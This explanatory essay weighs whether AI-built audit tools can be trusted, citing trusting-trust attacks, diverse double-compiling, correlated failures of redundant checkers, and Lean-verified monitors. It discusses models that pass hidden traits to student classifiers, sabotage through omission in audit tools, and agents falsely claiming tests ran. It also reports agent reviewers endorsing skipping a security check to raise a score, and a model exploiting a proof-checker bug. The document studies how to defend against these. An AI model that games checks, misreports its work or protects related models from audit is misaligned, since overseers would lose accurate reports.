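A fault that appears only under certain conditions could do far more damage in an audit tool than a fondness for cats. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such a fault can partly transfer from a teacher model to a student. Their teachers answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. Students trained only on the teachers' number sequences, with the teachers' probabilities for each next number, answered in French on 23.5% of the prompts with women's names and on none of the others. Those probabilities carry more information than the numbers alone. When students learned from just the numbers, the effect was weaker and took 50 times as much data. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof, and they did not establish whether such transfer matters in commercial training.

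A classifier trained on generated transcripts may share a base model with the model that wrote them. In that case, if the writing model tends to excuse certain lies, the classifier might pick up the tendency even though every transcript and label looks right. Developers can easily end up in this position. Anthropic, for instance, built its first Constitutional Classifiers from the model they guarded. Reading the examples is of limited use, and often nobody could read them all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that generated collections are typically too large to audit exhaustively.

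Having people write the transcripts might not solve the problem if a model still labels them. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can pass on traits just by marking which answers it prefers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits transferred through scores alone, when the student trained only on its own answers and saw no text from the judge.

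Using a different base model for the classifier is a more promising precaution, though it isn't guaranteed to work. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used a teacher model that favored, for example, the United Kingdom to write short, ordinary-looking answers. The researchers removed every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns or in which a judge, told exactly what to look for, detected the sentiment. The remaining data could still influence student models from other families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that transfer between different models is possible when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. But Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the phantom-transfer data, which people and models could often identify by reading the data. So the influence that transfers most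 readily between model families also seems to be one that a careful reader has some chance of detecting.

None of these experiments trained a classifier to do an audit. It seems plausible that a classifier could inherit a tendency to miss related models' lies, but so far this is an extrapolation from experiments involving owls, letter counting and French.

### Where the comparison with compilers fails

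Thompson's back door was invisible because nobody reads binaries. A generating model that answers the specification with a short Python program has produced something people do read. Any sabotage has to be somewhere in that text, so the auditor can check the output directly, which users of Thompson's compiler could not do in practice. (The computer still has to run the Python faithfully, but that is a worry about all software.)

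Reading a tool well enough to find its flaws is hard. Thompson's change added code, and a reviewer who had seen the altered source would have wondered what it was for. An audit tool can also be flawed because something is missing. If the program's list of phrases doesn't include "everything is green", no line looks suspicious, and the reviewer has to think of the phrase independently. Reviewers can also have the wrong priorities. The corrupted instructions in Roesner and Kohno's experiments were in plain English, and one of the agents submitted every proposed change to a committee of three language-model reviewers. In the runs with one of the models, all three endorsed leaving out the security check because doing so raised the score.

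With a prompted judge, the auditor can read the prompt but not the model that applies it. The prompt may define a false claim about tests correctly while the model is too lenient toward a certain style of excuse. A trained classifier has a similar problem, because the auditor can read the training examples but not what the classifier learned from them. This makes a neural network harder to inspect than a binary. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) observes that a binary follows deterministic logic, so a patient analyst could have found Thompson's extra instructions, whereas a compromised language model holds the equivalent of those instructions in matrices of weights. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a short forum post, uses the parallel to argue for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

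A compiler normally gives the same output for the same source, and *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) explains that diverse double-compiling, the standard check for Thompson's trick, relies on this. A language model can write a different program on each run, so one clean program doesn't show that the model is trustworthy, because the next may not be clean. But this variation also makes sabotage less reliable. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, one model produced an insecure helper tool in one of its two runs and then never used it.

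On the other hand, language models are much more flexible than Thompson's 99 lines of code, which recognised the login program by looking for one exact line of text. A programmer who happened to rewrite that line would have defeated the attack without knowing it. A language model can recognise a test for false claims however someone words it, so if a model did act to protect a related model, rephrasing the specification would be a poor defence.

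The comparison is also misleading about where most trouble comes from. Thompson's compiler did harm because he intended it to, but language models often make errors without an attacker, and some of these errors favour related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured one such bias, the extent to which judges favoured models trained on data from a related generator. This favouritism averaged 19.3% when the generator had learned from the judge's data and both used the same instructions, 8.9% when generator and judge only belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. Knowing how closely a tool's maker is related to the target helps an auditor estimate such errors, whereas distrusting the tool because of its maker's possible motives does not.

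### Possible and likely

Thompson claimed only to have demonstrated the "possibility" of this kind of attack, and its history since then gives some support to people who think his argument proves less than it seems to. According to Cox, Thompson let the corrupted compiler reach one other group at Bell Labs. The group noticed that a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and they eventually ended up with a clean version. A similar attack happened in the wild in 2009, when a worm made the compiler for the Delphi language insert the worm into the programs it compiled. But such cases are rare. Cox remarks that nobody needs Thompson's back door, since there are far easier ways to attack software, and that things go wrong much less often than one would expect given our careless habits.

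A developer who refuses to use any AI-built audit tool because Ken Thompson warned in a 1984 lecture against trusting code you didn't write yourself gives up a lot of useful auditing to avoid something that may never happen. Taken literally, Thompson's warning would also rule out the auditor's own computer, because he extended it to the hardware's built-in instructions.

This reply is weaker for audits than for compilers, though. People who use a compiler may have reasons to trust it that don't depend on the compiler itself, such as knowing who wrote it, and its developers usually have nothing to gain from sabotage. When a model builds a tool to audit itself or a close relative, its honesty is part of what the audit is supposed to test, so the auditor can't assume the model is honest in order to conclude that sabotage is unlikely. If the model that builds the tool has no connection with the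 target, there is less reason to expect it to protect the target, and the reply regains much of its strength.

The developers of the programming language Go limit their dependence on earlier compilers that might be compromised. Cox, who works on Go, explains that its compiler never has to build itself. Each version builds from an earlier release, going back to one written in C, and anyone can repeat the whole chain. An auditor could similarly have the tool written by an older model that has a long record of use and too little skill to deliberately leave a subtle gap. That model would probably make more accidental mistakes, but ordinary testing is good at finding those.

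The view is too strong as a general rule, because the maker's trustworthiness limits the tool's only to the extent that the auditor lacks other evidence about the tool. An auditor can get plenty of evidence about a hundred-line program that searches logs by reading its code. For a classifier trained on text from a closely related model, the auditor has little evidence besides test results, so suspicion of the maker should count for a lot.

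## The view that independently made tools can check one another

If an auditor doesn't trust the maker of a tool, a second tool from an unrelated maker can supply some of the missing evidence. Both makers may have faults, but they are less likely to share them. The strictest check of this kind comes from work on compilers that responded to Thompson's hidden back door. Henry Spencer sketched the idea in a 1998 post. Wheeler turned it into a tested method, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and his 2009 dissertation.

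### Compiling the compiler twice

Suppose an auditor has a suspect compiler binary and the source code it was supposedly built from, and wants to know whether the binary does what the source describes and nothing more. The check also requires the source code of the suspect's parent, the compiler that the developers say they used to build it. If a compiler builds itself, the two sources may be identical.

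The auditor first compiles the parent's source with a second compiler made by someone else. The auditor then uses the resulting parent to compile the suspect's source, and compares the output with the suspect bit for bit.

A match is possible even though two compilers almost never turn the same source into the same binary. Wheeler explains this with a program that prints the result of 2+2. Two working compilers will produce different binaries from it, but both binaries will print 4. The parent compiler is also a program, and its output is another compiler. The rebuilt parent contains different instructions from the original and may run much more slowly, but if both follow the same source, they must produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect contains a back door that isn't in the source, the rebuilt version won't contain it, and the two files will differ.

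Wheeler proved this with an automated theorem prover and had a separate program check the proofs. The main proof shows that if the two files match, the suspect corresponds exactly to its source. It assumes that the second compiler translates the parent's source correctly, and that the software the auditor uses to run the process and compare the files doesn't interfere. Another proof shows that the files always match if everyone has been honest and some further conditions hold, the most important being that the parent always gives the same output for the same input. A mismatch therefore shows only that some assumption was false, and the cause could be anything from sabotage to a date stamp in the file.

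The second compiler only has to translate one program correctly. It can be slow, buggy or even corrupt as long as none of that affects the translation. The auditor could choose a compiler older than the suspect one, since its author could hardly have planned for the suspect, or write a simple compiler and keep it secret.

Even a perfect match doesn't show that the source code is harmless. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that, as users discovered in 2016, quietly added data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't typically catch that, but it gives the auditor a good reason to believe that reading the source is enough.

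### Trying it on real compilers

For the 2005 demonstration, Wheeler tested tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The files didn't match at first because of two accidental bugs in tcc. It mishandled the sign of certain numbers, so a copy of tcc compiled by tcc chose longer forms of some instructions than a copy compiled by GCC. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those two held arbitrary values. After Wheeler worked around both bugs, the files were identical.

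The 2009 dissertation added a test on a sabotaged compiler. Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one corrupted in Thompson's manner. Both translated an ordinary sample program correctly, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source code, so neither test distinguished them. Diverse double-compiling produced a file that matched the correct compiler and differed from the corrupted one. The differences included instructions for detecting a login program, which a correct compiler has no reason to contain.

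Wheeler also tested the method on GCC to show that it works on a compiler of industrial size. Wheeler couldn't check the copy that came with Fedora Linux, because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it had built the file, and so built a fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 as the suspect and used Intel's compiler as the second one. The resulting files differed. After a long search, Wheeler traced the problem to GCC's build scripts, which reused a library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it as the documentation said. With that corrected, the files matched bit for bit.

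The method is evidently sensitive, since even small accidental faults made the files differ. But the only sabotage it caught in these demonstrations was in a small compiler that Wheeler already knew was corrupt, and the mismatches caused by accidental faults took a lot of investigation to explain. A less patient auditor might have dismissed the GCC discrepancy as harmless.

### Whether the trust just moves

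On LWN, a news site for Linux developers, paulj (2010) objected in *Security in the 20-teens* that Wheeler's method assumes an "unsubvertable oracle", a set of compilers that includes at least one nobody has corrupted in the same way as the others. Thompson had argued that you can't trust code you didn't write, and paulj thought this still applied to a second compiler written by somebody else. When the argument resumed three years later, paulj added that Wheeler had only moved from trusting one compiler to trusting several and assuming they were independent.

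Wheeler replied that an attacker now has to corrupt every compiler involved, and in matching ways. The attacker often won't know which ones to corrupt, because the defender chooses them and can do so after the attack. In *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (david.a.wheeler, 2013), Wheeler compared this to checking a company's accounts. Instead of trusting the company blindly, people hire an independent auditor, or two if they are really concerned.

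An auditor still has to trust something, as paulj says, but using a second compiler as a check is safer than using it as a replacement. Someone who switched to the second compiler would be exposed to any corruption in it. In diverse double-compiling, a corrupt second compiler either doesn't affect the one compilation it performs or causes a mismatch that somebody then investigates, unless its corruption happens to match the suspect's.

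How much each additional compiler helps depends on how separate the makers are. Wheeler thought an attacker had a "fat chance" of subverting ten compilers at once. But paulj pointed out that few people work on widely used compilers and that they move between employers. paulj also noted that a developer who tries a rival's compiler could pick up an infection from it. Wheeler considered this unlikely, partly because protected build servers usually produce the official binaries. Many students also write a simple compiler as coursework, so defenders have plenty of unconnected authors to choose from. Auditors of AI systems have far fewer unconnected authors, because few organisations train models that can write a good audit tool, and those models may share a base network or have learned from each other's output.

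### When there are no identical files to expect

If two models each write a program to flag transcripts in which an agent falsely claims to have run tests, the programs will differ in nearly every line even if both are good. Wheeler's second compilation removes such differences only because a compiler's source code determines its output down to the last bit. It wouldn't work here because the models start from a description in ordinary language, which many different programs can satisfy.

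No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so the auditor can't count on showing instead that these two do. Wheeler gives the standard argument that if such a procedure existed, two programs could each run it on the pair and then contradict its result, behaving differently if the result was "equivalent" and identically if it was "not equivalent".

The remaining option is to compare how the programs behave on actual cases. The auditor runs both over the same transcripts and has people read those on which the programs disagree. This takes little work because nobody has to label the transcripts in advance. Alternatively, the auditor can combine the verdicts automatically, for instance by taking the majority verdict of three programs.

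Either way, agreement between audit tools is much weaker evidence than a matching binary in Wheeler's compiler comparison. That comparison has only one input that matters, the compiler source, and covers all of it. An audit tool may have to read millions of transcripts, and agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. A compiler's output is also so long and detailed that two compilers are very unlikely to corrupt it identically by accident. Audit tools often output only "flag" or "pass", in which case two tools that are both wrong about a transcript always agree.

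*Beyond Trusting Trust*, by Bradley McDanel, proposes comparing the text of programs without running them. Several models each write a solution to the same task. For each solution, every other model calculates the probability of each successive token, and the system picks the solution that the other models rate most probable on average. McDanel hopes that if one corrupted model writes a back door, the others will assign it a low probability. The paper reports no experiments.

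McDanel's method depends on two stated assumptions: the models' origins must differ enough that they don't share a hidden weakness, and the malicious part must make up a fairly large share of the code. The second assumption is hard to meet. If a program is 1,000 tokens long and ten of them are ten times as surprising to the other models as the rest, the average surprise rises by only 9%, which could easily be lost among ordinary differences in style. The method is even less suited to a tool that leaves something out. A program that doesn't look for "everything is green" contains no strange tokens, and if most models would leave out the phrase too, the incomplete program may be the least surprising to them.

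### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers compared the behaviour of separately written programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, although it didn't rely on this to get them certified. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements.

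Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs usually don't fail independently, even when the teams that write them never communicate. If failures were independent, a second program would be an attractive check, because two programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together only once in a million.

Their argument starts from all the programs that developers might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is. If an auditor picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging this over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

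chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it makes joint failure more likely. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. The failures are therefore correlated even when the teams work independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon confirmed this correlation in an experiment.

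The effect can be large. Consider only transcripts that contain a false claim about tests. Suppose that in each of 1% of them, perhaps those with unusual wording, half of all the programs that models might write would miss the violation. In each of the others, only one program in a thousand would miss it. A randomly chosen program then misses 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, of the violations. If misses were independent, two such programs would both miss about 36 violations in a million. They actually both miss 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or about 2,500 in a million, which is 70 times as many. If the first program misses a violation, the second has a 42% chance of missing it as well.

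Disagreements between these two programs would still reveal many misses. But both programs would miss about a quarter of the violations that at least one of them misses, and the auditor would have no reason to look at those.

Voting does even less for this auditor. A single program misses about 6,000 violations in a million, and a majority vote of three misses about 5,000. Adding more programs hardly helps, because the vote still misses half of the hard transcripts. If 60% of programs failed on each hard transcript instead of half, voting would make the results on those transcripts worse. Three programs would miss 65% of them, five would miss 68%, and a very large panel would miss nearly all of them. A panel of seven or more would miss more violations overall than a single program. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is at least as good as a single program on average if no input causes more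 than half of the programs to fail, but an auditor can't assume that this condition holds.

An auditor who cares most about missed violations can do better by following up on a transcript if any of the three programs flags it. Only about 1,250 violations in a million would get past all three. This rule also offers some of the protection of diverse double-compiling, since one competent, uncorrupted program is enough to expose what two corrupted ones let through, whereas in a vote they would outnumber it. However, the rule produces more false alarms. If each program wrongly flags 5% of transcripts without violations, the three together could flag up to 15%.

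Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they worked with invented distributions too. For one of them, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if the versions failed independently, but under their formula it would take seventeen. The formula also gives an average over randomly chosen programs, and a particular pair could be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of their own combined system.

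They also thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ(*x*) for a real project, because that would take many independently written programs. This is less of an obstacle now that a model can write a short grading program for under 50 cents. An auditor could have a model write a hundred programs from the sentence about unrun tests, run them all on a set of known violations, and see which violations most of the programs miss. The results would apply only to that model and those violations, but they would show which kinds of transcript a second program from the same model is unlikely to help with.

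### Makers that find different things hard

The formula looks less discouraging if the programs come from different methods of development. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own measure of difficulty, since an input that is hard for people working one way may be easy for people working another. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two methods find the same inputs hard:

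chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example about transcripts, suppose that each method has its own 1% of hard violations. The programs are just as good individually as before, but the number of violations that both miss now depends on how much the two hard groups overlap:

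| Where the two programs come from | Violations both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| Same method | 2,501 |
| Two methods that share half of their hard cases | 1,256 |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 36 |
| Two methods that share no hard cases | 11 |

With no overlap, the pair does more than three times as well as expected under independence. But an overlap of half leaves half of the joint failures in place, so using two methods that differ only somewhat helps surprisingly little. The benefit depends on whether different transcripts are hard for each method, which an auditor has to check on actual cases.

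Littlewood and Miller describe a method of developing a program as a series of decisions, and show that different decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently. For someone building audit tools, the decisions include which model to use, whether that model writes a program or a prompt for a judge, and which examples it sees. For some systems that work as long as one version does, they found the best way to spread different methods among the versions. For majority votes of three, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody can verify in practice. This is another reason for an auditor to follow up every flag instead of taking a vote.

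Engineers also build what Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity into critical systems, for example by giving an aircraft instruments that measure altitude using different physical principles. An audit could do the same by giving its tools different evidence. If an agent forges a test run in its log, two programs that read that log will both pass it, whichever models wrote the programs. A tool that checks the test server's records, which the agent can't edit, could catch the forgery.

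## The view that the tool can be verified whoever made it

On the fourth view, anyone may build the audit tool, even the model under suspicion, as long as the tool comes with a proof that it does what it should. Finding a proof can take years, but checking a finished one is routine work for a small program. The auditor therefore has to trust only that program and the statement that the proof establishes. A proof can also cover every transcript the tool might read, whereas comparing independently made tools covers only the transcripts used in the comparison.

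### Programs that arrive with a proof

The idea is older than language models. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described proof-carrying code, a method that lets the core of an operating system safely run a program from an untrusted source. The recipient publishes a safety policy, and the sender compiles the program and attaches a proof that it follows the policy. The recipient works out from the code what must be true for it to be safe, then checks that the attached proof establishes this, so a proof about some other program would fail. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* adds that if someone tampers with the code and the proof and the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

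"Safe" here means only that the code meets the policy. Necula's main example is a hand-written function that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read and that it returns an integer. A function that returned zero for every list would also pass, because the policy doesn't require the result to be the sum.

The trusted base, meaning the parts that must be correct for the result to be believed, can be very small. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, kept theirs under 2,700 lines of code, when systems for running Java programs relied on 50,000 to 200,000. The specification, mostly a formal description of what each processor instruction does, took up 1,865 of those lines, more than the program that checked the proofs. Appel and colleagues warn that an accurate checker is no use if it checks the wrong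 theorem, so the trusted base includes every definition that the theorem's statement depends on. It can leave out definitions that appear only inside the proof, because the checker examines those.

Compiler researchers developed two related methods. In translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced in 1998, a separate program checks each compilation. It tries to prove that the output matches the source, and rejects the output if it can't. This method needs no proof about the compiler itself. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, instead comes with a single machine-checked proof that its translation is always faithful. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported testing CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found over 300 previously unknown bugs across the compilers, but after about six years of processor time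 they had found no wrong translation in the part of CompCert that the proof covered. The faults they found in CompCert were in places such as the unverified front end, which read the source code, and the formal description of one processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

An auditor could use either method for a program that searches logs for false claims about tests. Proving the program itself correct would correspond to CompCert, while proving each of its verdicts correct would correspond to translation validation. The second method might suit a tool too complicated to prove correct as a whole, because a verdict can come with evidence that is easy to check, such as the line of the log where a test run starts.

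### Proofs that AI systems write

The traditional objection to formal proof was how much work it took. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its models had written in 11 days.

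Anthropic's proof and most other recent AI-written proofs use Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, checks every step in the same way whether a person or a model found the proof. The method works for software too. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. A program that searches logs is much simpler than zlib, so the effort of proving it correct is no longer a good reason not to try.

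People still have to check that the proof proves the right thing. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, however, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No proof of it will compile, and somebody will eventually notice.

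A rule for an audit tool could have the opposite and more dangerous flaw of being too weak. Suppose the formal specification requires the tool to flag every transcript that contains a false claim about tests *and no commands*. A tool that flags only transcripts without commands would satisfy it. The proof would be valid and the kernel would accept it, but the tool would miss nearly every false claim about tests.

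Mismatches between a proof and what people think it proves are common. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code for about 38 doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland's review of its own 26 Lean files, found that 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, even though all 26 files passed six different checkers.

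Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. In October, Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain definitions that the statement depends on. Xena Project reports not having met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. Its best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof of it exists, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. An auditor can't count on the same reassurance, because a model can write a tool to fit a rule even when the rule is misdescribed.

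Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a different objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When a model converts a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the formal proof doesn't show that the written one is sound. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument, but an auditor doesn't need an English proof and can ignore the difference. Their broader result does matter to an auditor. They show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text, and that the problem is harder than even the best-known unsolvable problems in computing. Ordinary audit instructions are hardly less ambiguous than mathematics. But the auditor usually needs to translate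 one sentence rather than every possible text, and can ask the person who wrote it what they meant.

### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of numbers. He had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, accepted it.

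De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that under unusual conditions the kernel failed to check one part of a definition, which made it possible to prove a contradiction and therefore anything else. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug of its own made it accept the faulty expression. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in the kernel, but Kumar had used an older version. He thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Lean's developers published a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving a short version of the exploit.

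Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, saw this as a failure of the whole idea of second checkers. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialising in security had since found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes in a published proof, so this doesn't quite refute Paulson, but it shows that a second checker would have stopped proofs that exploited them.

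The way the false proof came about is disturbing for audits. Mathematicians who wrote proofs by hand had little reason to probe the kernel for bugs. But a model that gets credit whenever the checker accepts its proof also gets credit for exploiting a bug, and it may find one without anyone intending it to. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three more fixes for faults found by AI testing, each of which could have let the kernel accept a false proof.

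Lean's developers have responded partly by letting an AI system write a better checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, heavily supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library with about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

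This is perhaps the clearest working example of the fourth view, since people who rely on con-leche don't have to trust Claude's claim that it works. They still have to trust that the official kernel checked the proof correctly and that the compiler translated con-leche faithfully. To guard against compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. A compiler fault would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed, much the same reasoning as in Wheeler's double compilation. Users can also run a proof through all of Lean's kernels with one command. The view therefore still depends on independent checking, but concentrates it on one small program that thousands of people use and attack, instead of spreading it over every new audit tool.

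### Policy checkers with proofs attached

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to AI agents. The system reads a policy in ordinary language, such as a phone company's customer service handbook, and has a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, write a small program for each rule. For example, one rule in a shop's policy allows refunds for cancelled orders only to the original payment method. The program for that rule runs just before the agent cancels an order and compares the refund's destination with the original payment method. Each program checks whether the agent has followed or broken its rule, and can also report that there isn't enough information yet to tell. If the agent has broken the rule, it gets an explanation and another try. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

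In the version with proofs, the model writes a formal specification of each rule in Lean, a program that applies it, and a proof that the program flags exactly the cases the specification forbids. If the proof fails, the model tries again. A person has to read only the specification, but the method depends on their reading it, because nothing else prevents the model from fixing a failed proof by weakening the specification.

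Bhat and colleagues tested interwhen on 114 customer-service tasks for an imaginary phone company. The agent was a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B. It passed a task only if it left the customer's account in the right state and took the right actions to get there.

| Checks on the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% |
| The same, plus rules learned from past runs | 71.1% |
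| The same, plus a check that the agent has done everything the user asked | 87.7% |
| All of these, with the policy rules proved in Lean | 83.8% |

The version with proofs did about as well as the one whose Python programs people had reviewed by hand, with a gap equivalent to four or five tasks. This suggests that a proof can replace most of the human review. But the proofs didn't account for the large gains in the table. A proof that the programs matched the original policy would have been just as valid when the agent scored 42%. Most of the improvement came from rules that the written policy had left out, and from a small language model that guessed which actions each request required.

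These scores also measure how much the checks help an agent do its job, rather than how well they detect violations. Bhat and colleagues give direct detection results for two rules whose violations can be identified with certainty from the log. The checks caught every violation and raised no false alarms, and the agent went from following the rules in 62% of cases to following them in 100%.

The programs can only be right if their inputs are right. For actions, interwhen reads the name and details directly from the agent's structured commands, and Bhat and colleagues found no errors in 14,587 of them, which puts the true error rate below about 0.02%. A small language model picks out other facts, such as a customer's phone number, from messages. It made no mistakes in 398 tries, which is still compatible with an error rate of 0.7%. When a model had to work out an agent's moves through a maze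 from its written reasoning, it got five of about 12,000 positions wrong. However, a misleading claim about tests is harder to recognise than a phone number or a maze position.

### The running example as a logical rule

The rule *Flag any transcript in which the model says it ran tests that it did not run* depends on the order of events, since a test run after the claim doesn't make the claim true. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) introduces TRAC, a monitor for such rules. A model, or any other program, labels each step of the transcript with simple facts that are true at that step. A second program then checks the labels against the rule, which is written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

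The running example needs two labels. *Run* means that the agent started the tests at this step, and *claim* means that it told the user it had run them. A transcript breaks the rule if there is no run up to and including the step with the first claim. In symbols, the requirement is

¬(¬run U (claim ∧ ¬run))

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The monitor goes through the transcript one step at a time and rewrites the formula into whatever the remaining steps still have to satisfy. A step with neither label leaves it unchanged. A run makes it true, and the monitor reports that the agent has satisfied the rule. A claim without a run makes it false, and the monitor reports a violation along with the steps that led to it.

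The instruction doesn't settle whether a test run still counts once the agent has edited the code again, and this formula counts it. An auditor who wants a stricter rule can add a third label, *edit*, and require a new run after every edit before the agent may make another claim:

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the code | edit | undecided | undecided |
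| 2 | Starts the tests | run | satisfied | undecided |
| 3 | Changes the code again | edit | satisfied | undecided |
| 4 | Writes "everything is green" | claim | satisfied | violated |

A model could write a program for either rule and prove in Lean that the program gives the right verdict for every possible sequence of labels. No set of known-answer tests could prove this, because a program with a perfect score could still miss some cases.

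Assigning the labels still takes judgement. Fixed lists of phrases and commands miss the same kinds of cases here as they do in a simple log-searching program, so a language model has to decide whether "this should now work" counts as a claim. The labels also don't record which tests the agent ran, so an agent that ran one test out of 200 and reported that all of them passed would satisfy both rules. To catch that, the auditor needs more labels, and somebody or something has to compare the agent's claims with the tests it ran.

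Small labelling errors can also add up. Suppose that a labeller wrongly labels one ordinary command in 1,000 as a test run, and that its errors are independent. If an agent issues 200 commands before making a false claim, there is an 18% chance that at least one is mislabelled, which is enough to hide the lie. If the labeller also recognises only 95% of claims, the tool catches about 78% of violations, even though its logic is perfect. Auditors should therefore use plain programs for labelling wherever they can, and save the language model for the few steps that need it, such as interpreting the agent's messages to the user.

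The theorem that Alamdari and colleagues prove about TRAC also assumes perfect labels. Under that assumption, if TRAC reports a violation, nothing later in the transcript could make the agent compliant. They don't claim anything comparable for imperfect labels.

### Whether the logic is worth the trouble

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with a simpler approach, which skips the logic and asks a language model to judge the whole transcript. They used logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or did science experiments in simulated worlds, under rules such as "deliver package 1 before package 3". In all three worlds, TRAC had the highest F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. With a small model as the labeller, it beat much larger models that judged the logs directly. Even giving the judges the correct labels for every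 step didn't reliably help them, so their main difficulty seems to have been keeping track of the order of events.

In a further experiment, models read invented sequences of events and had to decide whether one event ever followed another. Small models became less accurate when about ten steps separated the two events, and their accuracy eventually fell close to chance. Leading models could handle distances of up to 1,000 steps with this simple rule, but they did worse with a more complicated rule and as the number of rules grew from one to 20.

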